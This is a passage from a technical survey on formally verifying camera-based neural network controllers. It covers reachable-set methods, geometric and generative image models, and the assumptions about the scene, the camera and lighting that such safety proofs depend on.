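The first test was an aircraft steering along a taxiway, on a grid of 128 × 128 cells. Starting from one cell, the older method, which kept separate ranges for state and command, reached 55 cells after two steps. Keeping the relation between state and command reduced this to 40. Unrolling two steps into one calculation, so that the verifier rounds only once, reduced it to 25. Over a longer run, the older method settled at 661 cells and the two-step version at 240.

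In the second test, a car had to brake before hitting a stopped vehicle. It issued a new command every 0.05 seconds, and the grid had 10,000 cells. One-step analysis couldn't prove a single cell safe, even with the car far away and almost at a standstill, because each cell covers a speed range of 0.3 m/s. If the car brakes at 2 m/s², one step slows it by only 0.1 m/s, so part of the cell's range stays in the same cell. One-step analysis therefore can't rule out a car that never slows down and eventually crashes. Three steps slow the car by 0.3 m/s, which moves the whole range out of the cell.

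Three-step analysis proved 2,669 cells safe, up from 384 with two steps. Simulation had found crashes from another 3,463, so 3,868 remained undecided. Longer unrolling was too slow. Cai and colleagues also tried having the controller issue five commands a second instead of twenty. Simulations then found 4.4% more unsafe cells, but only 3.5% of the grid stayed undecided. This proof applies to a car with the slower controller, so the change is worth considering at the design stage but doesn't help with a car that already exists.

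### Controllers that watch moving objects

Cai and colleagues' generator is a trained network, so their proofs hold only for the images it produces. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) instead uses an explicit geometric model in the same kind of loop. It treats the scene as a stack of flat pictures, one for each moving part, and describes how each picture shifts or rotates as the state changes.

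One of their examples is Acrobot, a simulated arm with two links. The picture of the first link rotates by the first joint angle, $\theta_1$. The picture of the second rotates by its own angle, $\theta_2$, and also moves with the end of the first link, to $(r\cos\theta_1, r\sin\theta_1)$, where $r$ is the length of the first link in pixels. Each part $i$ has a picture $Y_i$ and a mask $\alpha_i$, which is 1 where the part covers a pixel and 0 elsewhere. After moving all the pictures and masks, the model stacks them over the background $Y_0$:

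$$Y=Y_0\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-\alpha_i)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i Y_i\prod_{j=i+1}^{n}(1-\alpha_j)$$

This is the same blending sum as for splats, with the parts numbered from back to front. The order is fixed, so there is no sorting problem.

To find the reachable set for one step, the method does the following:

1. It works out how far each part can rotate or shift for the given range of states.
2. It calls DeepG, an existing tool that finds linear bounds on each pixel of a transformed image. DeepG fits the bounds to sampled transformations, then limits how far the true pixel value can stray outside them and corrects for that.
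3. It bounds the blending sum with a modified version of CROWN, which accepts DeepG's lines as its starting point.
4. It passes the resulting linear pixel bounds through the controller to get a range of commands.
5. It combines the range of commands with the range of states in the equations of motion.

For more steps, it feeds the result back in.

The soundness argument combines two existing theorems, one for DeepG and one for linear bound propagation. It goes stage by stage, like the soundness argument for AbstractSplat. The paper doesn't give a separate proof for the whole chain, but the argument is simple enough that a separate proof is hardly necessary.

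The method tracks how the pixels depend on the pose up to the controller's output. But the algorithm printed in the paper passes the states and commands to the equations of motion as two separate ranges, which is what made the car's bounds grow so much in the example above. Carrying the linear bounds on the command into the equations of motion would fix this, if the software doesn't already do it. Estornell and colleagues suggest bounding several steps in one calculation or splitting the range of states.

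The method was tested on three tasks from Gym, a collection of simulated control problems: Acrobot, Pendulum (a single swinging arm) and CartPole (a cart balancing a pole). Each controller was a fully connected network with six layers, trained by reinforcement learning on colour images of up to 100 × 100 pixels. A single image doesn't show speed, but the method can accept velocities as inputs alongside the pixels.

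According to the paper, the computed boxes contained the sampled states and stayed useful for several steps. In standard CartPole a step lasts 0.02 seconds, so five steps cover a tenth of a second. The boxes loosened over time, most for Acrobot's second link, which moves more than the first. They were also looser for larger images. Each image size had its own controller, so it isn't clear whether the larger images are harder to bound or their controllers behave less predictably.

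The paper measures looseness by adding up the gaps between the box and the nearest sampled state in every dimension. For CartPole this adds metres to radians and to speeds, so the totals can't be compared between tasks.

The next table gives the time in seconds to bound the images. It doesn't include bounding the controller or the motion.

| Image size | Pendulum | CartPole | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|---|
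| 10 × 10 | 0.12 | 2.48 | 2.34 |
| 25 × 25 | 0.36 | 4.83 | 4.92 |
| 50 × 50 | 1.13 | 5.96 | 6.03 |
| 100 × 100 | 4.32 | 17.28 | 26.20 |

These times are short compared with those for splats. Images of 100 × 100 pixels have 16 times as many pixels as images of 25 × 25, but took only 4 to 12 times as long. DeepG takes longer when the range of poses is wider, so later steps are slower than early ones.

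The scenes are much simpler than an airport, though. Rotating, shifting or resizing a stored picture can't show the side of a building that comes into view as the camera moves past. Even for a flat arm, rotating a picture of it gives slightly different pixels from drawing it at the new angle. So the guarantee holds for the simulator only if the simulator makes its images the same way, and the paper doesn't report how closely the two agree. Estornell and colleagues acknowledge that real scenes would need a further argument linking simulation to reality.

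Durand and colleagues compute linear pixel bounds of the kind this method needs, for a camera moving over flat ground. Nobody seems to have combined their bounds with this method, but doing so might allow a closed-loop proof for a runway with painted markings, without the black-and-white camera used in the landing proof.

### Reducing the growth

Geng and colleagues found that the vision part of the loop causes most of the remaining over-approximation in their systems, which use a trained network to generate images from states. The usual way to tighten a reachable set is to split the starting cell along its widest dimension. With a camera, the widest dimension may hardly affect the image, while a small change in another dimension alters many pixels. Geng and colleagues instead run quick simulations to see which split makes the most difference to the controller's commands. If simulations suggest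 that a cell contains both safe and unsafe states, no tighter bound could prove the whole cell safe or unsafe, so they split it along the estimated boundary between the two.

On CartPole, splitting every dimension in half left 21.88% of the starting states undecided within the time limit, compared with 8.18% for their method. Cells in a reconstructed scene could be chosen the same way, since the method only needs to simulate the loop.

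*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* deals with the accumulated error by applying a sequence of methods, starting with the one that takes the least computation. It first simulates many flights or drives from each cell to find failures. For the remaining cells, it computes reachable sets one step at a time, splitting where necessary, and unrolls several steps together only if that fails. As a last resort, it computes one set forwards to an intermediate step and a second set backwards from the unsafe states, then checks that the two don't meet. Each set covers only some of the steps, so it accumulates less error.

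This procedure settled every cell of the braking problem when it used Cai and colleagues' image generator, including the 38% that Cai and colleagues had left undecided. It settled more than 80% of the cells on a colour version with a different generator. Both results count cells where it found a crash as settled.

### Reconstructed scenes in the loop

No one seems to have published a closed-loop proof through a splat or NeRF renderer yet. Mitra, a co-author of *Abstract Rendering*, has a current project on certified rendering, geometry and video generation, but the publications highlighted on his page don't include one.

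The computation per cell would be less of an obstacle if the verifier computed the range of commands for each cell once and reused it at every step, as the landing proof's state machine does. The partitions in the classification tests would still produce an enormous number of cells. A controller may tolerate wider cells than a classifier, since a slightly wrong steering angle is often harmless, but experiments would be needed to find out how much wider.

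Other researchers use reconstructed scenes in working robots, but with weaker guarantees. *TAIL-Safe* (2026) feeds a robot's learned controller images from a splat scene that it updates ten times a second, and computes a safety score for the current situation. It uses a Lipschitz constant of 2.31 to argue that small rendering errors can't change the score suddenly. The constant was measured, so it could be too low for a situation the measurements missed. *To Do or Not to Do* (2026) uses synthesised views to find regions of states from which a robot arm can carry out its task. It then applies a classical condition for staying inside a region, that the motion at the boundary never points outwards.

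Probabilistic methods avoid bounding every image. In 2022, Hu and colleagues introduced camera-motion smoothing, which takes a vote among a network's answers for many randomly shifted camera poses. If one answer leads by a large enough margin, it stays the most common answer for every camera movement up to a certain size. Sampling gives an estimate of the margin, so the guarantee holds only with high probability. It also applies to the vote rather than to the original network. According to *Abstract Rendering*, the first version needed dense 3D point clouds and covered only small movements. A later version is more efficient but still covers only modest movements.

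*Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a probabilistic guarantee to a robot's actions. The method leaves the large image-processing network out of the set calculation and measures how much its output varies when the camera pose changes at random. It then passes a set of that size through the smaller network that chooses the action, which is trained to keep the resulting range of actions narrow. Finally, calibration on sampled runs gives a radius that the change in action stays within with a chosen probability. The guarantee holds for camera poses drawn from the same distribution as the samples, so a rare pose can still produce a dangerous action that the guarantee doesn't cover.

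## What must be true of the scene and the camera

Every proof described so far is about a modelled camera in a modelled scene. To see when it also holds for the vehicle, let $M(s)$ be the set of images the model allows in state $s$, and let $C(s)$ be the image the real camera records there. The proof carries over if

$$C(s)\in M(s)\quad\text{for every state } s \text{ in the computed reachable set,}$$

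and if the equations of motion are right. The vehicle starts inside the reachable set. Its camera records an image in $M(s)$, so the controller issues a command in the range the verifier computed, and the next state is inside the set too. The same argument covers every later step.

In most geometric models, $M(s)$ contains just one image. A real camera image will hardly ever match it in every pixel, so the condition almost always fails if it requires an exact match. But the argument still works when the two images differ, as long as the real image leads to a command within the computed range. Geng and colleagues build their image generator on this idea, and train it to match the camera only in what the controller responds to. For example, if a controller ignores the sky, the model doesn't need to get the clouds right, but proving that the controller ignores the sky requires verifying it over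 many different skies.

### The conditions for each method

The table lists what each kind of model assumes. In the last row, "tractability" means that the calculation gets much harder without the condition. "Soundness" means that a proof can be wrong about the real vehicle if the condition is false.

| Model | Geometry known | Static scene | Target in full view | Colour and lighting | Camera calibration | Allowed motion | Image noise | Clutter |
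|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway lines | Both edges, exactly | Yes | Ends must be ahead of the camera | Black and white | Exact | Position and pitch | None | None |
| Flat signs and markings | Whole shape, exactly | Yes | Yes | Black and white | Exact | All six dimensions, limited range | Limited number of pixels | Only what the mask removes |
| Triangle scenes | Every surface, exactly | Yes | Not needed | Fixed | Exact | Position only | None | Must be in the model |
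| Splat and NeRF scenes | Reconstructed, or within a stated range | Yes, apart from stated ranges | Not needed | Fixed, or within a stated range | Exact | Position and small turns | None | Must be in the model |
| Stacked pictures | One picture per part | Parts move with the state | Not needed | Fixed | Fixed camera | Flat shifts and rotations | None | Fixed background |
| Purpose | Both | Both | Soundness | Both | Mainly soundness | Both | Both | Both |

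If the model leaves out a surface, the verification doesn't cover images that show it, and the vehicle might hit it. Each object that moves independently adds its position and velocity to the state. A pedestrian on flat ground adds four numbers, and dividing the range of each into ten parts multiplies the number of cells by 10,000.

Having the whole sign in view matters most for pose estimates. When part of the sign is outside the frame, many poses may fit the visible part, and the error bound no longer holds. This condition is easier to handle than the others because it depends only on the pose, so the proof can check it.

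Limiting motion keeps the number of cells down, and in triangle scenes, ruling out rotation also keeps the regions simple. But a real aircraft rolls in gusts, and a model without roll leaves out the images this produces. A roll of 5 degrees moves a point 100 pixels from the image centre by almost 9 pixels.

Assuming fixed colours lets the verifier treat the brightness of each surface as a constant, and assuming no noise avoids an extra unknown for every pixel. If these assumptions are false, the real images fall outside the set the verifier checked.

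For flat targets, Santa Cruz and colleagues define a cluttered image as one in which a pixel is lit if either the target or the clutter lights it, so clutter can switch pixels on but never off. A white van beside a sign counts as clutter under this definition. If a dark van is parked in front of the sign, the pixels it hides aren't covered by the definition and have to fit within the noise allowance.

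### Errors in the camera and the runway

For an aircraft on the centreline, the pinhole formula puts the edge of a runway of width $W$ at a distance of $d=fW/(2z')$ pixels from the image centre. Small errors in the focal length and the width change this distance by about

$$\Delta d\approx d\left(\frac{\Delta f}{f}+\frac{\Delta W}{W}\right).$$

With a focal length of 250 pixels and a runway 40 m wide, the edge appears 10 pixels from the centre at a depth of 500 m. A focal length that is 2% too long moves it by 0.2 pixels. Santa Cruz and Shoukry take 40 m as the standard width, but many large runways are 45 m wide, which moves the edge by 1.25 pixels. Both errors grow as the aircraft gets closer, reaching 1 pixel and 6.25 pixels at 100 m.

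Even a 0.2-pixel error matters in a black-and-white image, because it gives the edge a 20% chance of landing in a different column in any given row. Over 100 rows, about 40 pixels will be wrong, with 20 dark that should be lit and 20 lit that should be dark.

A wrong runway width in the model also causes errors in pose estimation. Suppose a level aircraft is 1,000 m from a 45 m wide runway and 50 m up, but the model gives the width as 40 m. The near end of the runway appears in the image exactly where the model would place it for an aircraft 889 m away and 44 m up. If the real runway is also 12.5% longer than the modelled one, the real and modelled images are identical, and no test on the image can reveal the error. The estimated distance would be off by 111 m, however tight its certified bound. Pilots know a version of this problem as the runway width illusion.

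Errors in how the camera is mounted affect the whole image. An angular error of 0.1 degrees shifts everything by 0.44 pixels, or by 3.5 pixels if the focal length is 2,000 pixels. Wang and Liang (2026), in *Robot-Aligned 3D Gaussian Splatting for Precise Reaching with Wrist-Camera VLA Policies*, calibrate a robot's wrist camera because design drawings give its intended position but not the small offsets of the real mounting. They then view a flat surface from new positions and measure how far the observed points lie from the plane.

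Santa Cruz and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that the optical axis meets the sensor at the centre of the image. If the axis is 3 pixels off centre, the image shifts as if the camera had turned by 0.7 degrees. Lens distortion is worst far from the centre. If the correction software leaves an error of 0.5% there, a point 300 pixels from the centre appears 1.5 pixels from its modelled position.

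The state-to-image map is accurate only if the camera records an image in an instant and the controller uses it immediately. With a delay of 40 milliseconds, an aircraft flying at 60 metres a second acts on an image taken 2.4 metres back. If the aircraft turns at 20 degrees a second during an exposure of 10 milliseconds, the image smears by almost a pixel. The image then depends on how fast the aircraft is moving as well as on its pose.

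Most of these errors are fairly easy to include in a proof because each adds only one or two numbers with a known range. If the focal length is between 245 and 255 pixels, the edge at 500 m is between 9.8 and 10.2 pixels from the centre, and the verifier can check that whole range with the same runway network. The real focal length stays the same throughout the flight, but a verifier that works one step at a time may allow it to change at every step, which is sound but makes the bounds looser.

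### Shadows, weather and glare

Changes in light affect many pixels at once. Suppose a white marking has a brightness of 0.9, the asphalt around it has 0.2, and software makes a pixel white if its brightness is above 0.5 and black otherwise. A shadow that cuts brightness to 40% leaves the marking at 0.36, so it disappears from the black-and-white image. Glare that adds 0.4 to the asphalt's brightness raises it to 0.6, so the asphalt turns white.

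The usual formula for fog replaces the brightness $J$ of a surface with $tJ+(1-t)A$, where $A$ is the brightness of the fog and $t$ is the share of light that gets through. If visibility is 1,000 m, meaning that $t$ falls to 2% at that distance, $t$ is about 14% at 500 m. With $A=0.7$, the marking then has a brightness of 0.73 and the asphalt 0.63. Both are above the threshold, so it doesn't separate the marking from the asphalt.

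A renderer could include this kind of fog with only two extra unknowns, the fog's density and brightness, because it already computes the distance to each surface. Shadows are harder because their shape depends on the sun and on objects that may be outside the frame. Glare can come from reflections inside the lens, which don't correspond to any point in the scene.

Event cameras avoid part of the problem, but they still pick up the edges of shadows, and a straight edge could look like a runway marking.

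### How accurate reconstructed scenes are

Reconstructing a scene avoids measuring every surface by hand, but introduces errors. *A Comparative Evaluation of Geometric Accuracy in NeRF and Gaussian Splatting* (Zieliński, Vykysalý et al., 2026) compared reconstructions of 19 tabletop scenes with laser scans of the objects in them. A robot arm moved the camera along a fixed path to take 274 pictures of each scene.

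Points in the standard Gaussian splat reconstructions were on average 5.24 mm from the true surface. Nerfacto, a NeRF method, averaged 3.78 mm, and a version of splatting that uses flat discs averaged 3.15 mm. For standard splats, 75% of the points were within 5 mm of the surface and 40% were within 2 mm, compared with 82% and 50% for Nerfacto.

These are good results for a robot that picks up objects, but a proof depends on the largest error. A quarter of the splat points were off by more than 5 mm. The study also measured the error at points taken from the reconstruction, which for splats are typically the centres of the blobs. A renderer blends whole blobs, so the error in the image may be larger or smaller.

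The effect of such an error depends on its direction. With a focal length of 250 pixels, a point 1 m away that is 5 mm too far to the left appears 1.25 pixels from its true place. If it is instead 5 mm too far away and in the middle of the image, it appears in the right place, and the error shows up only when the camera moves. After a sideways move of 20 cm, the point shifts by 49.75 pixels instead of 50. So a reconstruction can match photographs taken near the original viewpoints and still be wrong from the viewpoints a vehicle reaches when it drifts off course.

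Photographs alone don't determine the size of a scene either. Zieliński and colleagues fixed the scale with four printed markers of known size, and Wang and Liang used the known positions of the robot's arm. An error in scale has the same effect as an error in runway width, but it applies to the whole scene. If the scale is off by 1%, an aircraft 1,000 m from the runway records the image that the model assigns to 990 m or 1,010 m.

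Wang and Liang provide indirect evidence that rendered images resemble real ones. They trained a robot to reach for parts of a computer motherboard using only images rendered from a splat scene. With 1,500 rendered movements, it reached the right place in 80.0% of attempts with a real camera. A robot trained on 150 movements that people had steered by hand succeeded in 58.7%. The rendered images were evidently close enough to real ones to learn from, but the comparison doesn't isolate image quality because the robots had very different amounts of training data. The success rate also doesn't bound the error in any one image.

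A proof would need a statement such as "from any pose in this range, no rendered pixel differs from the real one by more than $\varepsilon$". Mitra and colleagues mention a safety controller that uses a NeRF to predict what a vehicle will see next. Its developers leave bounds on the reconstruction error to future work.

### Making the model match, and its limits

One remedy is to prove safety for a larger set of scenes. *Abstract Rendering* can bound images over ranges of colours and positions. A range works best when it describes a physical cause. If the sun's brightness scales the whole image by an unknown factor, a single number describes the change, and the verifier can track how all the pixels brighten together. However, each new range loosens the bounds or adds cells. The proof also covers only the changes that somebody thought to include, so a proof for a range of positions of two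 trees doesn't cover a scene where a crane has been added.

Another remedy is to allow a limited number of wrong pixels. Santa Cruz and colleagues define their allowance as a worst case, so the wrong pixels can be scattered, clustered along the edge of the target or caused by a systematic fault in the sensor. Such an allowance can cover the 40 wrong pixels from the focal length error above but, as they acknowledge, not a large object in front of the target or a general change in the light. A shadow that changes 5% of a 640 × 480 image affects 15,360 pixels, five times the allowance in the tests with the real road sign.

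Engineers can also test the model against real images taken from known poses. The most direct test runs the controller on each image and checks that its command falls in the range the proof used for that pose. If it does, the proof covers that moment, even if the real image looks different from the rendered one.

Such tests give a statistical bound on the failure rate. If 10,000 images drawn at random from normal operation all pass, we can be 95% confident that at most about 0.03% of such images would fail. The landing in the earlier sections uses 1,000 images, so this still allows an average of up to 0.3 failures per landing. Testing whole flights measures the failure rate per flight directly, but it takes 300 flights without a failure to show that no more than about 1% of flights contain one. These bounds don't apply to conditions missing from the tests, such as snow.

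The last remedy is to monitor the conditions during operation and hand over control when they no longer hold. Mitra and colleagues describe a method that has found ranges of ambient light and sun angle in which automated landing is safe. It fits a bound on the perception error to data from a wide range of conditions, checks whether the landing is safe with that bound, and narrows the range until the check succeeds. A vehicle can measure the light and compute the sun's angle from the time and its position.

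Other conditions are harder to observe. For example, Mitra and colleagues point out that a vehicle may not know the true positions of the vehicles around it. Comparing the camera image with a rendered one catches many mismatches, but it misses a runway that is wider and longer by the same factor, because the two images match perfectly. The vehicle also needs a safe action to take when a monitor raises an alarm, and an aircraft 10 m above the runway has few options.

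### Guarantees that depend on samples

Some guarantees look deterministic but contain a number estimated from samples. For example, Santa Cruz and colleagues describe the error bound for flat targets as deterministic. Its formula is deterministic, but it contains $\delta$, the largest distance between poses that share an image, which they estimate by comparing images on a grid.

A grid can miss nearby poses that share an image (see the section on position estimates). If a camera with a focal length of 250 pixels moves sideways at a distance of 100 m from a target, a corner of the target shifts by 2.5 pixels per metre in the image. With a grid step of 0.5 m, every grid pose gives a different image, so the estimate of $\delta$ is zero, although two poses nearly 0.4 m apart can share an image.

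The same numbers also give a guaranteed limit without sampling. A corner that moves by at least one pixel must land in a new column, so two poses 0.4 m or more apart can't share an image. Santa Cruz and colleagues outline a version of this calculation for all six dimensions, using the smallest rate at which the projected corners can move as the pose changes. It needs a separate check for symmetry, because a symmetric sign can look the same after a turn that moves every corner.

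The error bound for flat targets doesn't need $\delta$. The reconstruction error and the match to the real camera are more serious, because the proof depends on them and the evidence for them so far comes from samples.

### Learned image generators

One can also train a network to produce the image instead of building it from geometry. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) does this for an aircraft steering along a runway, using a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from the training images. The image-producing network takes as inputs the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers that represent everything else that changes the picture. The training data were 10,000 flight-simulator images, all taken along one 200 m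 stretch of runway and reduced to 8 × 16 pixels.

A generator like this can reproduce worn paint, skid marks and uneven light without anyone writing equations for them. The proof then covers every image the generator can produce, but these may not include all the images the camera records. Katz and colleagues developed a test for this, in which a verifier finds the closest image the generator can make to each training image for the same state. For the generator they chose, the worst match had the runway's edge line at a slightly wrong angle. Another generator had learned only the views between the dashes of the centreline, so a proof using it would have left out most of the dashes.

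This test is careful, but it covers only the training images. The range of the two extra numbers is also somewhat arbitrary. Katz and colleagues trained with values from −1 to 1, found odd-looking images near the ends of that range, and verified only from −0.8 to 0.8. They report that narrowing the range hardly affected the match with the training images, but the numbers have no physical meaning, so nobody can tell which lighting or weather was excluded.

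Cai and colleagues, who verified the braking car with images generated by a GAN, say that safety with those images doesn't guarantee safety in the real world. They present their method as analysis that goes beyond simulation and testing.

Newer generators fix some of these problems. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, the extra inputs are physical quantities such as lighting, so a range of inputs corresponds to a range of conditions. Its colour images for the braking car also scored higher on a standard similarity measure where 1 means identical, at 0.823 compared with 0.489 for a GAN with 130 times as many parameters. However, the reference images came from a simulator, and the paper notes that no formal guarantee links the generator to the camera.

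Geng and colleagues measured how far the vehicle's path changes when generated images replace the original ones. Over 20 starting states, the average difference was between 0.07% and 0.8% of the range of states for three simple control tasks, and 4.45% for a braking car. This measurement is close to what a safety proof needs, but an average over 20 starts isn't a bound. Their generator depends on the controller. When they gave the most weight to matching the controller's commands, the error in the images grew by up to 10.8 times while the paths stayed close. Retraining the controller could therefore require retraining the generator, whereas a geometric model works with any controller.

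Geometric models have an advantage over generators when someone can measure their parameters independently. A surveyor can measure a runway to the centimetre, and the pinhole formula converts any remaining error into pixels for every pose. A generator has no such parameters, and only further tests can show whether it is right between its training states. The advantage is smaller for a splat or NeRF scene, which is also fitted to images. Its projection still follows exact geometry, but its shapes and colours are estimates, much like a generator's weights.

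### Whether geometry extends to complex scenes

Researchers who use learned generators often object that geometric models can't handle complex scenes. Katz and colleagues argue that an exact geometric map from states to images often doesn't exist in real settings. Cai and colleagues say that geometric camera models are accurate but don't apply to complex scenarios, and cite the 2023 work on triangle scenes.

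This is out of date as a claim about how much detail a model can contain. The interval image method has since handled a model of London with over 100 times as many edges as the largest scene in that work, and *Abstract Rendering* has bounded images of scenes with more than 750,000 Gaussians. Reconstruction also removes most of the manual work of modelling a real place.

The objection still applies to proving something useful about such a scene. The pixel bounds for reconstructed scenes can be loose even for tiny turns, and nobody seems to have used one in a closed-loop proof yet. Learned generators don't clearly do better. Their closed-loop proofs use small images of a runway, a single stopped car or a simple simulated task, and Geng and colleagues expect their own method to struggle with cluttered backgrounds and large changes in lighting.

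Reconstruction also doesn't help with scenes that change. It records a place as it was when someone photographed it, including parked vehicles and shadows. A hangar 20 m high casts a shadow 35 m long when the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon, and 113 m at 10 degrees. A splat scene made from morning photographs keeps the morning's shadows in its colours. Engineers could reconstruct the airport at several times of day and verify each version, but the proofs wouldn't cover the hours in between unless the model also described how the shadows move.
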